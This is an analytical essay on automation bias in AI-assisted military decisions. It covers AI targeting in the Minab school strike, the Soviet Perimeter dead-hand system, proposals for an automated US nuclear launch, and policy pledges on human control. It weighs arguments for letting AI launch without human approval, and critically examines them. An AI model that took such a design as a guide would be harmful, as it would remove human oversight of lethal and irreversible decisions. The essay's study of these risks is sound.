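People tend to distrust a machine once they have seen it fail, even if it is usually right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reviews research finding that people also become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. During a nuclear alarm, the shortage of time could push an officer to accept the warning, while the stakes and a history of false alarms could push the officer to doubt it.

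Military crews have both trusted wrong information from machines and overlooked correct information. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification. On the Vincennes, the crew overlooked the correct altitude on their own consoles. Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

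Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Suppose a machine classifies 95% of contacts correctly, a calm officer classifies 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right about 68% of the time. If stress lowers the officer's accuracy to 86%, the machine is right in about 76% of disagreements. Stress therefore gives the officer more reason to defer, but it also makes the officer less able to recognise when the machine is wrong.

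### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

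Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice would contradict them about half the time, so they changed their answers in at most about 46% of disagreements. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

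However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

People changed their answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This fits the idea that pressure increases reliance on advice, but it is weak evidence about time pressure because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

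In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group responded to the two almost equally.

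The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably includes many people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the figure would otherwise mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of rounds in the analysis is also close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the analysis included rounds where people were already right. The 45% therefore may not show that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

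Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. That is possible, but in their analysis a person's AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers. They took the test three years after the public did, and by then AI chatbots had become common.

Neither experiment frightened anyone, so we can't tell from them how fear would affect an officer's trust in a machine. In both, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more willing to defend that answer. A targeting officer who sees the machine's recommendation first has no earlier answer to defend. The experiments also did not measure errors of omission.

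### How advice could lead to nuclear war

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could cause such a war without launching anything itself. They think it could worsen leaders' psychological blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information.

Psychic numbing is one blind spot that AI advice could leave in place or worsen. A briefing that gives deaths only as numbers, as the surveys for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* did, would do little to correct it, even if the numbers were accurate. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also warns that AI may give commanders ready-made lists of options. Sharon Weiner's survey showed that the options on such a list can change people's choices.

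Speed is dangerous because each side reacts to the other. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) warns that a clash between two AI-equipped forces could escalate too fast for people to stop it. It also argues that armies will have to let AI make some decisions, because those that refuse will lose to those that don't.

The stress experiments support the worry about too much information. Acute stress impaired working memory mainly when people had a lot to remember, so a leader who receives twenty AI summaries during an alarm may cope worse than one who receives two. Each part of Slovic and Lin's argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from separate studies, none of which shows how often the dangers would combine to start a war.

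Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* recounts an incident from a CNN investigation that shows how a wrong answer can gain authority. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when an official looked more closely and found the error.

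Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the case exposes the limits of keeping a human in the loop. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* credits the human in the loop with preventing the raid, but also sees a serious weakness. Both readings have some truth. Several people acted on the report before one official sought more evidence, and the standard format may have made a chatbot's guess look like checked intelligence.

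Biddle writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the episode could have led to human extinction. A raid on a Chinese ship would have been dangerous, but nuclear war would still have required several more decisions by both governments.

### The case for better warning

AI could also make a nuclear alarm less frightening. In 1979 officers took about six minutes to confirm that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Software that compared the sensors' raw data might do this in seconds, as long as the false data had not reached it too. If a president had eight minutes to decide, saving two minutes on assessment would give him ten. A clear report that two of three sensors had detected nothing might also calm everyone in the conference.

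The same tools could counter some of the blind spots that worry Slovic and Lin. A briefing program could always list waiting as an option, describe what a strike would do to a city and state which facts remain unconfirmed. This would help only if designers included those features and users kept them switched on in a crisis.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries more confident that they could retaliate after an attack have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. It also predicts that psychology and organisations will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology will. If so, a faster warning system makes leaders safer only if they use the extra minutes to check the warning, and they could instead use them to prepare a larger response.

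### Maven and the school in Minab

AI saved the US military time in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran the American attack, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 streams of data to help officers find and prioritise targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in an Army corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

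US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. One target was a primary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

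The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to check targets. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The site was a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though the officials did not know why.

The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

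The parties give different accounts of responsibility:

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Unnamed officials in the Pentagon inquiry | Old intelligence, rushed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed |
| Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | AI helped staff process data quickly, but people made the final decisions about what to attack |
| Palantir | It is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
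| United Nations investigators | There are reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime |

Cooper's statement, reported in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, is about the military's use of AI in general and does not cover what anyone checked at Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the UN finding is not binding.

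In March, members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The public therefore doesn't know what Maven displayed about the site, how long anyone spent reviewing it or whether the person who approved the strike saw a recent image.

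If the officials are right, some staff made an error of omission, treating the lack of an alert from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The aircraft experiments could not measure this form of automation bias. But the strike might have happened without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials chose the wrong building and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI may have contributed at Minab mostly by letting a small staff approve far more targets than they could check.

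Nothing in these accounts suggests that fear or anger caused the mistake. Unlike a crew facing a missile, the United States also set its own deadline, by choosing when to attack and how many targets to hit on the first day.

### What makes approval a real check

According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), a central risk is that an AI system makes a wrong decision and its operators lack the time or information to challenge it. Their approval is then a formality. The time needed for approval depends on the number of decisions as well as their difficulty. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, so finishing in a day would require about 21 people working around the clock. Planners without enough people can start earlier or attack fewer targets.

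A crew defending a ship can't create time this way. If they have eight seconds to respond to a missile, asking an officer to approve each shot may add little, and people have to do most of their checking beforehand, when they decide where the system may fire and at what targets. The Patriot batteries needed that kind of advance check in 2003.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the machine against. A second officer who reads the same outdated database will probably approve the same school as a target. At Minab, a recent satellite image or the analyst's note from 2019 could have supplied the missing evidence. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. It could be a useful second check, but not an independent one if it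 relies on the same records. Reviewers could also record their own assessment before seeing the machine's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse without being punished for slowing an operation down. Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, quotes an Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system had selected in Gaza and felt he had "zero added-value as a human". Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the reviewers' problem was not automation bias, and more time would not have changed the standard they had to apply.

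A second person can help if either person can stop the attack. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates has called for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and for more time to judge whether a warning is reliable. A subordinate who saw only the same screen as the first person would add little protection.

People also need practice in refusing a machine's advice. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had experienced a diagnostic aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always thoroughly enough. Armed forces could provide similar training by adding schools, hospitals and friendly aircraft to the targets in an exercise without telling the reviewers. They could then count how many of these planted errors the reviewers caught and how many genuine targets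 they wrongly refused. Repeating the exercise with tired reviewers and a short deadline would show how pressure affects their performance.

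## Should a nuclear launch decision ever be automated?

People who want to automate nuclear retaliation mostly worry that a leader will die or run out of time before giving the order. They say much less about leaders being frightened or angry. The main questions are therefore whether a machine could retaliate more reliably than people and how often it would launch by mistake. The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation, but its system still involved a few people.

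### How Perimeter worked

During the Cold War, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. American presidents therefore gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Bruce Blair (2014), a specialist on nuclear command, explains that Soviet leaders did not want to share that authority. They dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" retaliation system called Perimeter.

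Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. His account and the summaries in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the military's General Staff sends a message that switches the system on. The message includes part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
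2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership and waits a set time for a signal.
4. If no signal comes, authority to launch passes to a small team in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets take off. They carry radio transmitters, and during a flight of about 30 minutes they send launch orders to the missile fields below.
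6. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested the last steps on 13 November 1984. One missile relayed a launch order to a second, which took off 40 minutes after the first and flew from Kazakhstan to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence saw both launches but attached little importance to them.

Perimeter did nothing until someone switched it on, so people controlled the first step. It is less clear how much they controlled the last one. Blair wrote that the team in the bunker only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman's book on the system, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes officers who "could launch" the rockets once all the conditions were met, which suggests that they could also refuse. Soviet leaders had also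 considered a design in the early 1980s that would have let a computer alone give the order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*.

If the officers did have a choice, nobody knows what they would have done. They would have decided with hardly any information, believing that their leaders and perhaps their families were dead.

Perimeter was also meant to keep leaders from launching in a hurry. If they knew that retaliation would follow in any case, they could wait to see whether a warning was real. This is a serious argument for a dead hand, and it would apply to frightened leaders as well as calm ones. But the Soviet Union also adopted a policy of launching on warning, so its leaders may never have used the extra time.

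An accidental launch would have required three things at once: the Perimeter system switched on, a false sign of a nuclear explosion and a break in communications. That combination is very unlikely in peacetime. In a crisis, leaders may already have switched the system on, and an attack with ordinary bombs could cut communications. The accuracy of the sensors would then be the only safeguard against a mistake. RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, treats a false indication from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. Russian officials said in 2011 that the system was ready for combat and in 2018 that it had been "improved", without explaining how.

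### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two specialists in nuclear deterrence, made the best-known proposal for an automated US system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that new weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby might reach its target in six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning. An enemy that believed it could destroy the US command system before the president gave an order might be tempted to try.

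They considered four responses. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack, or station missiles close enough to put its enemies in the same danger and so push them towards arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack and order a response the president had chosen beforehand.

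They added details five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted it, and the president would decide. In automatic mode, the system would carry out that choice itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so.

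Automatic mode would delegate the authority to decide to AI. Lowther and McGiffin say it would not, because the president would have chosen every response in advance. But a machine would still decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled, and the launch would go ahead without human approval.

Their proposal is also riskier than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and then for a loss of contact with Moscow. In automatic mode, the American system would respond to missiles still in the air, when the president might be alive and reachable. A false alarm could therefore start a war even if no nuclear weapon had exploded.

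They propose two protections against false alarms. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, with a person stepping in if they disagreed, and both infrared satellites and radar would have to detect the missiles. These protections would catch many faults, but not false data fed to every algorithm, like the test scenario of 1979.

The existing American procedure relies on officers to discuss a warning in a series of conferences, each more senior than the last. *Nuclear Weapons, AI and the June 1980 US False Alarms* (2023) notes that nobody had convened the highest conference, which brings in the president, before 1980. Every earlier false alarm had ended at a lower level. A system fast enough to respond to a missile that arrives in six minutes would have to skip most of these conferences.

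### Is warning time really shrinking?

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that new weapons have changed the balance. On a long route, Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give the president more time. Its target is harder to predict, but the president would still know how many were coming. Russia's nuclear torpedo can hit ports, but it can't reach the headquarters of US nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia designed most of these weapons to get past American missile defences rather than to kill American leaders before they can respond.

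He is more persuasive about some weapons than others. A cruise missile fired from close by could still arrive within minutes, and that danger isn't small just because it is old. But even a successful attack on Washington would not destroy the submarines at sea. The United States might lose the person with authority to give them orders, but there are simpler ways to deal with that than automating the launch decision.

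O'Brien also doubts that a machine would understand what was happening. Lowther and McGiffin mention the program that mastered the board game Go, but Go players can see every piece, whereas in a war an enemy will feed false data to sensors and then start destroying them. Some satellites and communications links support both nuclear and conventional forces, so a conventional war could damage them before anyone used a nuclear weapon. A system that treated missing data as a sign of attack might launch by mistake, while one that ignored missing data might fail to respond to the surprise attack it was built for. AI has improved enormously since 2019, but better reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because the evidence would be missing or false.

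### How much does emotion matter to the case?

Lowther and McGiffin say little about emotion. In their first article they remark that AI can weigh alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner". In the second they say that showing presidents their earlier choices could help them avoid the bad decisions people make under great stress.

Their argument is about speed and survival, and it would hardly change if the president were perfectly calm. A calm president still couldn't respond in time to a missile that arrived undetected, or respond at all if killed. If the president were terrified but safe, with hours to decide and submarines ready to retaliate, most of the case for automation would disappear.

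Their remark about stress also supports manual mode, in which a person still decides. In laboratory studies, acute stress makes it harder to hold a lot of information in mind, so planning ahead is sensible. But presidents could plan ahead and rehearse without a dead hand. A plan made in peacetime also has weaknesses. The president would be choosing among death tolls on paper, where psychic numbing is a danger, and would know nothing about the crisis in which the system might carry out the choice.

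Automating retaliation makes it more certain by removing a leader's reluctance to launch, which comes from horror and mercy rather than panic. In a 1972 exercise, officers asked the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to press a button that would launch missiles. According to a Soviet general's recollection, reported by History News Network, Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. A leader who reacts like that might not retaliate after a real attack.

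### An experiment on automated threats

Perimeter was meant to deter an attack on the Soviet Union. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a country could also use the threat of an automated nuclear launch to get away with an invasion. Such threats usually lack credibility because carrying them out against another nuclear power would be suicidal, but a computer wouldn't account for that unless someone programmed it to.

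*Delegating Destruction* reports three preregistered experiments in Britain that tested the idea. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the weapons, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

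| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12 points higher when automated | Higher when automated | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower when automated | No significant difference | 9 points lower when automated |
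| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher when automated | Higher when automated | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Participants who faced the automated threat were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect. In the second experiment, the difference in willingness to back down was no longer clear.

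Puzzlingly, the politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. Another possible explanation is that reading both versions hinted to the MPs what the researchers expected.

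All three experiments found some advantage for automated threats, but the advantage differed between experiments and the effects were modest. In the first experiment, support for defying Putin was still between 42% and 47%. Participants were also told that the system was definitely switched on, which a real government would struggle to establish. Even so, the results give a reason to doubt the AI Frontiers commentary's view that no government is likely to let AI decide on a launch, because an aggressive government might see an advantage in doing so.

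### Why a threat that works can still be dangerous

An automated threat is more frightening because it makes a launch more likely if the other side doesn't give way. Some governments will not give way, so a threat that succeeds more often can still cause more nuclear wars. The overall chance of a launch is

P = d × l + (1 − d) × f

where d is the chance that the target defies the threat, l is the chance that defiance leads to a launch, and f is the chance of a launch by mistake when the target has backed down.

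Suppose a target defies an ordinary threat 45% of the time, the leader carries out the threat in 10% of those cases, and nobody launches by mistake. The chance of nuclear use is then 4.5%. Now suppose that automating the threat lowers defiance to 35%, a slightly bigger fall than the one among MPs, but that the machine launches 90% of the time when defied and launches by mistake in 1% of the other cases. The chance of nuclear use rises to about 32%. Defiance would have to fall to about 4% to bring it back to 4.5%.

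These numbers are invented, but the experiments give no sign of an effect large enough to compensate for a machine that nearly always launches. The invading leader might accept the gamble because he gains territory if it succeeds and shares the harm with everyone else if it fails.

Automating nuclear launch decisions would be more dangerous if both sides did it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare an automated threat to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The tactic works if the other driver can still steer, but if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash.

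### What people add, and where AI could help

In 2026 Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, argued in the journal *Survival* that human departures from procedure have kept nuclear deterrence safe. According to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet that quotes the article at length, he thinks deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, and that all three depend on people. In his view, doubt, fear and caution help to prevent war even though they look like flaws, and a machine that followed its instructions exactly would lack them.

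His main examples are the moon echo of 1960 and Stanislav Petrov's false alarm. He writes that if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would almost certainly have launched, but other specialists dispute this. The moon echo is a poor example of breaking the rules, because the NORAD officers who checked the warning were doing their job. Both cases show that people can use knowledge the warning system lacks, but not that disobedience is generally safe. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, which made war more likely.

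Orlando also argues that AI can't cope with unfamiliar situations, citing computers' failure to pass CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. This is weak evidence about current AI. A stronger argument is that nobody could train or test a launch system on real nuclear attacks, however capable its software.

He doesn't expect every country to keep AI out of its launch decisions, and he sees one benefit in that. An attacker who suspects that retaliation is automatic and free of human conscience may be less likely to attack. This seems to conflict with his conclusion that automation would not improve security. The two claims are compatible if suspicion alone is enough to deter, since a country could then benefit from rumours that it has an automatic retaliation system without taking on the risks of having one.

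Depp and Scharre, who study military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, also oppose dead hands but think AI could improve early warning and make it harder for an enemy to destroy a country's ability to retaliate. Much depends on how the software presents what it finds. If it detects a missile taking on fuel and reports "preparing to launch", it has added a conclusion that may be wrong, whereas a report of "fueling" may lead an analyst to look for more evidence. They also ask whether two systems with different algorithms and training data should have to agree, much as satellites and radar do now.

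O'Brien gives an example of what such software could do. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* taking on cargo at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis. Software that had linked them in time would have warned Kennedy that an invasion might face nuclear weapons.

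In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helps to analyse large amounts of data (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped to shape the government's policy, says that it would be a mistake to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, as long as the president decides whether to launch.

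### Weapons that already fire automatically

Navies have let machines fire without human approval for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own. A missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to respond, and waiting for a person to decide may mean losing the ship.

These guns have hit friendly forces by mistake. In 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the US frigate Jarrett fired at decoys released by the battleship Missouri and hit the battleship. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target. Nobody died in either accident, and navies kept using the guns.

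The comparison with nuclear launch fails on several points. A close-in gun can only reach a few kilometres, so a mistake does limited damage, while a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy a country. The gun destroys the incoming missile, but retaliation does nothing to stop warheads already on their way to a city. Waiting is fatal for the ship, but a country with submarines at sea can retaliate hours later. Crews can also test the gun against practice targets, correct its faults and switch it off in crowded waters. The case for automatic defence gets weaker as the weapon's range grows and friendly aircraft come within reach, as happened in 2003 when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

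In the 1980s, during work on the missile shield known as "Star Wars", the US Congress passed a law requiring "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before even a system for defence against nuclear missiles could act.

### What governments have promised

The United States, China, Britain and France are among the nuclear powers that have made some public commitment to human control, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Russia, which has the only known dead hand, had not done so when they wrote. The wording varies a good deal:

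| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| US policy review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision | Which actions are critical |
| British policy, 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times | How far AI may shape the advice politicians receive |
| US defence law for 2025 | AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision | AI's part in warning and advice |
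| US and China, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control, and how either side could check |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear-armed states should publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command under human control | How much control is enough |

The American policy is the broadest because it covers the information that reaches the president. It doesn't specify whether an officer could simply read out an algorithm's recommendation to attack or would have to understand the data and form a separate judgement, a question Depp and Scharre raise. The policy appears to rule out a dead hand, but they want the government to say so explicitly. A future administration could replace the policy.

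A law would be harder to undo. In April 2023 members of both parties introduced a bill to ban spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control", but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The defence law Congress passed in December 2024 contains only a statement of policy on this issue, with no penalty for ignoring it.

The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was not a treaty, and Pranay Vaddi, who worked on it at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't even call it an agreement. He still counted it as a success that both governments published the same sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, sees the statement as a sign of growing international consensus.

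The UN resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. A promise of "human control" with no further detail might not exclude even Perimeter, because a person switches it on and officers in a bunker take part in the launch. To rule out such a system, a pledge would have to say that a person with enough information and authority must approve each launch at the time.

### Changing the procedure instead

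If the worry is a leader's judgement under pressure, other changes deal with it more directly than a dead hand does:

| Change | Effect on a rushed, frightened decision | Effect on an angry order with no attack under way | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More decision time | Reduces the rush | Little | Leaders may still feel they must hurry |
| No launch on warning | Removes most of the rush | Little | Some missiles may be lost |
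| A second person's consent | Adds a check | Adds a check | Delay, or no answer if one person is dead |
| Dead hand | Lets the leader wait, if it acts only after explosions | None | Launch by mistake |

O'Brien suggests some cheap ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, so that the president could stay safely in the air for longer. He also mentions Britain's letter of last resort, sealed instructions from the prime minister that submarine captains open if an attack has destroyed the government. Like a dead hand, the letter allows for retaliation after the leaders die, but a captain must first conclude that the country is gone, and can take days to do so. A speaker in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that AI early warning could also gain time, but adds that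 more people expect AI's errors to make crises more dangerous.

Giving up launch on warning would do more, because it would remove the deadline and let a president wait for proof that the warheads were real. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) describes decades of criticism of the policy by insiders. One study for Congress that discussed the danger was so secret that researchers have not been able to find a copy.

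Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But the incoming warheads would arrive whether or not the president launched first. Launching early would save American lives only if it destroyed enemy missiles still on the ground, or if the policy had deterred the attack. Their argument about the cost of forces that can survive a first strike is stronger, since the United States might have to replace missiles in silos with ones that move by road or rail. A president who waited would also decide after warheads had exploded, with much better evidence but probably with more grief and anger.

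Blair proposed going further by taking all nuclear forces off alert and storing warheads apart from their missiles, so that nobody could launch within minutes. Partial steps may achieve little. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) calculated that limiting each side to about 500 warheads on high-alert missiles would not lower the risk of a launch after a false alarm. Russia's forces would be just as vulnerable to a first strike, so its leaders would still feel they had to use their missiles quickly or lose them.

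Requiring a second person's consent, such as the vice president's, would provide a check on a president who orders a launch in anger when no attack is under way. Warning systems and dead hands do not address that danger. The delay would do little harm in that situation because no missile would be on its way.

The stressed officer in the earlier hypothetical example lets through 30% of false alarms and rejects 20% of real attacks. If a launch needed the consent of two such people who judged independently, only 9% of false alarms would lead to a launch, but 36% of launches in response to real attacks would be blocked. That trade-off is a good one for a country that could still retaliate later. The rule would also need a list of substitutes, because an enemy could otherwise prevent retaliation by killing either person.
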